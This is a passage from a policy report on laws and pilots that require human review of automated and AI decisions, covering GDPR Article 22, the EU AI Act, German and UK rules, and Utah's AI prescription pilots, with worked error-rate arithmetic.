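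How an agency's funders measure errors partly determines whether the agency counts claimants' losses. In 2026 Michigan introduced an AI tool that helps staff check food-aid cases before the money goes out, because they can review only relatively few by hand. A new federal law requires states to pay part of the cost of food aid, depending on how often they make payment errors. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites the Brookings Institution's observation that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error under this measure. Michigan could therefore lower its official error rate while more eligible people went without food aid.

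## Legal rules on how much a person must do: Europe and Utah

Michigan's unemployment agency must now have a person verify every finding of fraud. The European Union has had a much broader rule since May 2018, which covers banks and employers as well as public agencies. Rules like these require a minimum amount of human work on each case, which limits how much labour a decision aid can save.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

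Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would normally count. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It allows three exceptions:

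- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

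The article does not specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidance that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is close to high human involvement, and Poland's hurried profiling interviews would probably have failed it.

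Article 22 also applies to each decision separately. If the invented agency reads only 1,000 of its 10,000 files, the other 9,000 decisions are still solely automated and need an exception. Without one, the agency has to read every file, which takes 5,333 hours instead of 533.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision. The change would help lenders and insurers more than public agencies, which rarely make decisions under a contract.

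### When somebody else acts on the score

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

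The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA could deny making a decision and the bank could not explain the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

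The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". If courts treated a low override rate as evidence that a lender draws strongly on algorithmic recommendations, the lender might tell its staff to override more often to look independent, which could make its decisions worse. For example, if only 40 per cent of overrides are right, staff who override 1 per cent of 10,000 recommendations add a net 20 errors, while staff who override 5 per cent add a net 100.

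In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data. A formula alone is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. Counterfactuals of this kind made automated refusals seem fairer in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

### People who must act and people who can step in

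*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to merge. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them.

Suppose an agency's computer drafts refusal letters every week. The agency could require an officer to approve each letter, or it could send the letters on Friday unless she stops them. She can prevent any refusal under either rule, but only the first requires her to act in every case. If she is ill, no letters go out under the first rule and all of them go out under the second.

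Whether a person is a gate or can only step in does not show how carefully they assess cases. Someone whose signature is required is a gate even if signing has become routine. Poland's clerks were gates because the software could not calculate a profile until they had entered the answers, yet they almost never changed the result. An officer who can only step in might investigate a few doubtful letters thoroughly.

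Timing also matters for a person in the corrective role. Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before a decision takes effect from those who review decisions later and can only improve future ones. A third group sets limits in advance, for example by choosing which cases the system may handle. The later people intervene, the more easily they can work from a sample of cases, but the less they can do for the person whose case went wrong.

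The same employee may hold both roles, a problem that Baum and Laux think system designers need to address. For example, an officer who signs 60 letters a day would find it hard to notice that she has stopped reading them.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to review a decision before it takes effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring that a person be able to intervene. Developers must design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, credit, recruitment and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority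 and support.

Article 14 does not generally require the overseer to open every file. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so an agency could in principle meet the duty with low human involvement. It would still need an exception under Article 22 for the decisions nobody examined, because both laws apply.

The Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. It does not mention under-response, so an overseer who rejects good advice, as many bail judges did, can satisfy the article's wording while making decisions less accurate.

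The Act sets a minimum number of people for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras with face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule also does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as those used to unlock a phone.

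Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces and reports 100 matches, half of them false. Each verifier takes two minutes per match, confirms 10 per cent of the false matches and rejects 10 per cent of the true ones.

| | One verifier | Two verifiers, both must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 3.3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| False matches confirmed | 5 | 0.5 |
| True matches rejected | 5 | 9.5 |

Adding a second verifier prevents nine in ten of the remaining false identifications but nearly doubles the number of true matches lost. This result assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently, but two people who look at the same poor photograph and know that the computer has found a match will probably make some of the same mistakes. The procedure still saves nearly all the labour, because the computer rules out the other 99,900 faces without anyone looking at them.

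As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. For most high-risk uses, the EU postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using. Until these dates, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in individual decisions.

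### Laws that let the machine decide

National law can authorise solely automated decisions under Article 22, and Germany has used this power cautiously. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a public authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. A computer may therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it may not make a discretionary decision in someone's favour on its own.

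This rule excludes many of the decisions for which agencies want predictions. If a law leaves it to an official to weigh how likely somebody is to reoffend, section 35a does not allow a computer to decide alone. The decisions it allows a computer to make probably take an official less time per case, though there may be very many of them. The test also does not always identify the cases that need a person. A finding of fraud has a legally correct answer and involves no discretion, so the test might have allowed a system like Michigan's. Another provision would have protected people better, because it requires German authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss.

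German tax law goes further and provides for selective automation. Tax offices can assess a return without an official unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, such as an explanation the taxpayer has entered in a free-text field. The software that picks out risky returns must send them to officials, who can also choose returns themselves. The software must also select enough other returns at random for a full check, and the authorities must regularly review whether it works. The law expressly directs them to consider administrative efficiency.

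The random checks can reveal errors that the software does not flag as risky. The free-text field lets taxpayers involve an official before the assessment rather than afterwards.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, an organisation can generally make significant decisions by machine if it informs people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

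The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act sets no minimum reading time or override rate, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

This approach can save far more labour than requiring staff to assess every case. If 3 per cent of the people in the invented agency's 10,000 cases ask for human intervention and each review takes 30 minutes, staff spend 150 hours on reviews instead of 5,000. But if the algorithm is wrong in 800 cases, the 300 reviews can correct at most 300 errors, and only if everyone who asks received a wrong decision. A low number of requests may mean that the decisions are good or that people don't know they can object.

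| Rule | May a machine decide alone? | Human work required |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | Meaningful involvement in each decision, or safeguards under the exception |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not settled by this article | Effective oversight, and two verifiers for certain biometric matches |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if another law permits it and there is no discretion | Consideration of relevant facts that people report |
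| UK, 2025 Act | Generally yes, with limits for sensitive data | Human intervention when someone asks |

Both the GDPR and the UK Act reduce an organisation's duties once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. A bank whose staff really assess each application does not have to offer the right to human intervention. Banks therefore have a reason to describe a brief glance as an assessment, and applicants have little chance of proving otherwise because they never see how long anybody spent on their files.

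### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, insisting that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive meaningful human review.

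According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make it easier to introduce algorithms that might otherwise be unacceptable. A legislature worried about errors and bias hears that an official will make the final decision and allows the system. When the system fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official without correcting the underlying fault.

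Michigan's review supports part of this. Investigators who saw only the computer's misleading wage averages failed to stop many false accusations, and a rule requiring an investigator in every case might have made such accusations seem better supported.

Green wants "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why one is appropriate. It would also need evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was poorly suited to the task, the agency could not use it, even with a person in charge. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for public review and approval.

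Human oversight does sometimes work, as when Allegheny's hotline staff disregarded faulty risk scores. Such cases don't show that people can do this reliably, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the information and time the reviewer has. Baum and Laux likewise hold that oversight is effective only if the person with the power to intervene is prepared and able to use it.

Public approval may not be a strong safeguard either. If voters care as little about the thoroughness of a review as the participants in Chen and colleagues' court experiments did, they could approve the nominal oversight that Green wants to prevent. Preventing it would then depend mostly on the demand for evidence.

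That evidence is expensive and goes out of date. Agarwal and colleagues needed about 3,500 participants to measure how well people checked statements with an AI's help, and they estimated that the small benefit of having people decide every case would become a loss with a model released two years later. An agency that won approval in 2024 for having a person review every case would now be relying on a result that no longer holds.

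The AI Act partly addresses the criticism because it also regulates the systems themselves. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and achieve appropriate accuracy. Many public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. But the Act does not require the public to approve the system, and a body can comply without testing experimentally whether its own overseers correct more errors than they add.

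### Utah's acne prescriptions

An agency can also gather evidence while using a system and reduce human review as the evidence builds up. Utah has tried this with medical prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with an industry's regulator to relax rules for one company for a limited time. State and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

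In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients must be at least 18. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and refers anything else to the company's clinicians.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

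1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

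To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The two stages with full review last at least four weeks and eight weeks. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

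In Baum and Laux's terms, the physicians start as gates and then become reviewers, who mostly influence later decisions but can still change a treatment that has begun. If a review takes five minutes (an invented figure), the first 100 patients, with two reviews each, need 17 hours of physicians' time, and the next 400, with one each, need 33. Reviewing a case afterwards takes as much work as approving it beforehand, but the patient is treated sooner. Dropping the second review saves some labour, but sampling saves much more. For 10,000 patients, physicians would spend about 83 hours on the sample instead of 833 on reading every case once.

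A person harmed by an unreviewed prescription can still hold the company responsible. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for harm that the AI's output causes. This addresses Green's concern that companies will shift the blame to whoever was supposed to supervise.

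### What 100 or 500 patients can prove

Suppose the true rate of serious adverse events is e. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients with no such event, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Among 10,000 later patients, those limits would mean 300 and 60 serious adverse events. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the pilot's first 500 patients had one. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no such event.

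Even these limits are too favourable to the AI. In the first stage, the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it, so a clean record reflects the work of the AI and two physicians together. Only the results for the next 400 patients show how the AI performs when it prescribes alone, and a clean record among them puts the rate below 0.75 per cent. Some harms may also appear only after the review period ends.

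The formula does not apply to the agreement target, because that target allows mistakes. If the physicians disagree with the AI in 5 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 per cent. With 25 disagreements in 500 cases, it could be as high as about 7 per cent. Two physicians who approved everything without reading it would report 100 per cent agreement. The state could check for careless review by including a few prescriptions known to be wrong and counting how many the physicians reject.

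Reviewing a 10 per cent sample provides less protection than the figure suggests. If 1,000 patients a month use the app, physicians review 100 of them at random, and finding no errors in a month shows only that the error rate is below 3 per cent. Five months without errors would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent, but only if the company does not change the AI in the meantime. The duty to review every side effect helps more with harms that patients notice and report than with a treatment that doesn't work.

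Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A test that large could support a much lower limit than the pilot can, but the limit can't be calculated unless the company also states how many errors it found.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's experience with another company, Doctronic, shows why results from before a launch need checking. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not to issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in Doctronic's data, the AI's recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases.

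Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew during the pilot's first five months. In the remaining cases, the first physician asked for more information and a second reviewed the request. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The sample was small, and the figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

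The 97 per cent figure depends on a lenient way of counting. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The renewal system would fail the acne pilot's 95 per cent standard on the first physician's judgement alone, but pass once the second opinion was counted. A state that sets such a threshold therefore needs to define agreement before it sees the results.

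The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a clinician. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the clinical referrals overly cautious. If that share applies to all referrals, about 870 of every 10,000 requests would be referred unnecessarily. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but some requests that need human assessment would no longer get it.

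After the company moves to sampling, physicians will still see about 35 per cent of all requests if they handle the 28 per cent that the AI refers and check a tenth of the rest.

The strength of the evidence from the early stages also depends on how the company counts cases. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the first 250 patients are reviewed before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Axios instead reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. If none of 250 cases went wrong, the error rate would be below 1.2 per cent. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug, so the result would provide almost no evidence about a rarely used medicine. Counting by class gives much better evidence but takes correspondingly more work.

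A Utah pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions has stricter targets than the acne pilot. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of 250 cases reviewed before renewal and more than 99 per cent of 1,000 reviewed afterwards. Monthly sampling begins only after both targets are met. If the AI passes both stages, the true rate of disagreement after launch is probably below about 1.6 per cent.

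Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. In an April 2026 letter, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, and let the pilot continue. That was a fair answer about the patients being treated at the time, but the pilot is meant to reach a stage where physicians no longer review every renewal. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and it told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

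Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the phase that requires a practitioner to authorise every request. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, recorded no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.
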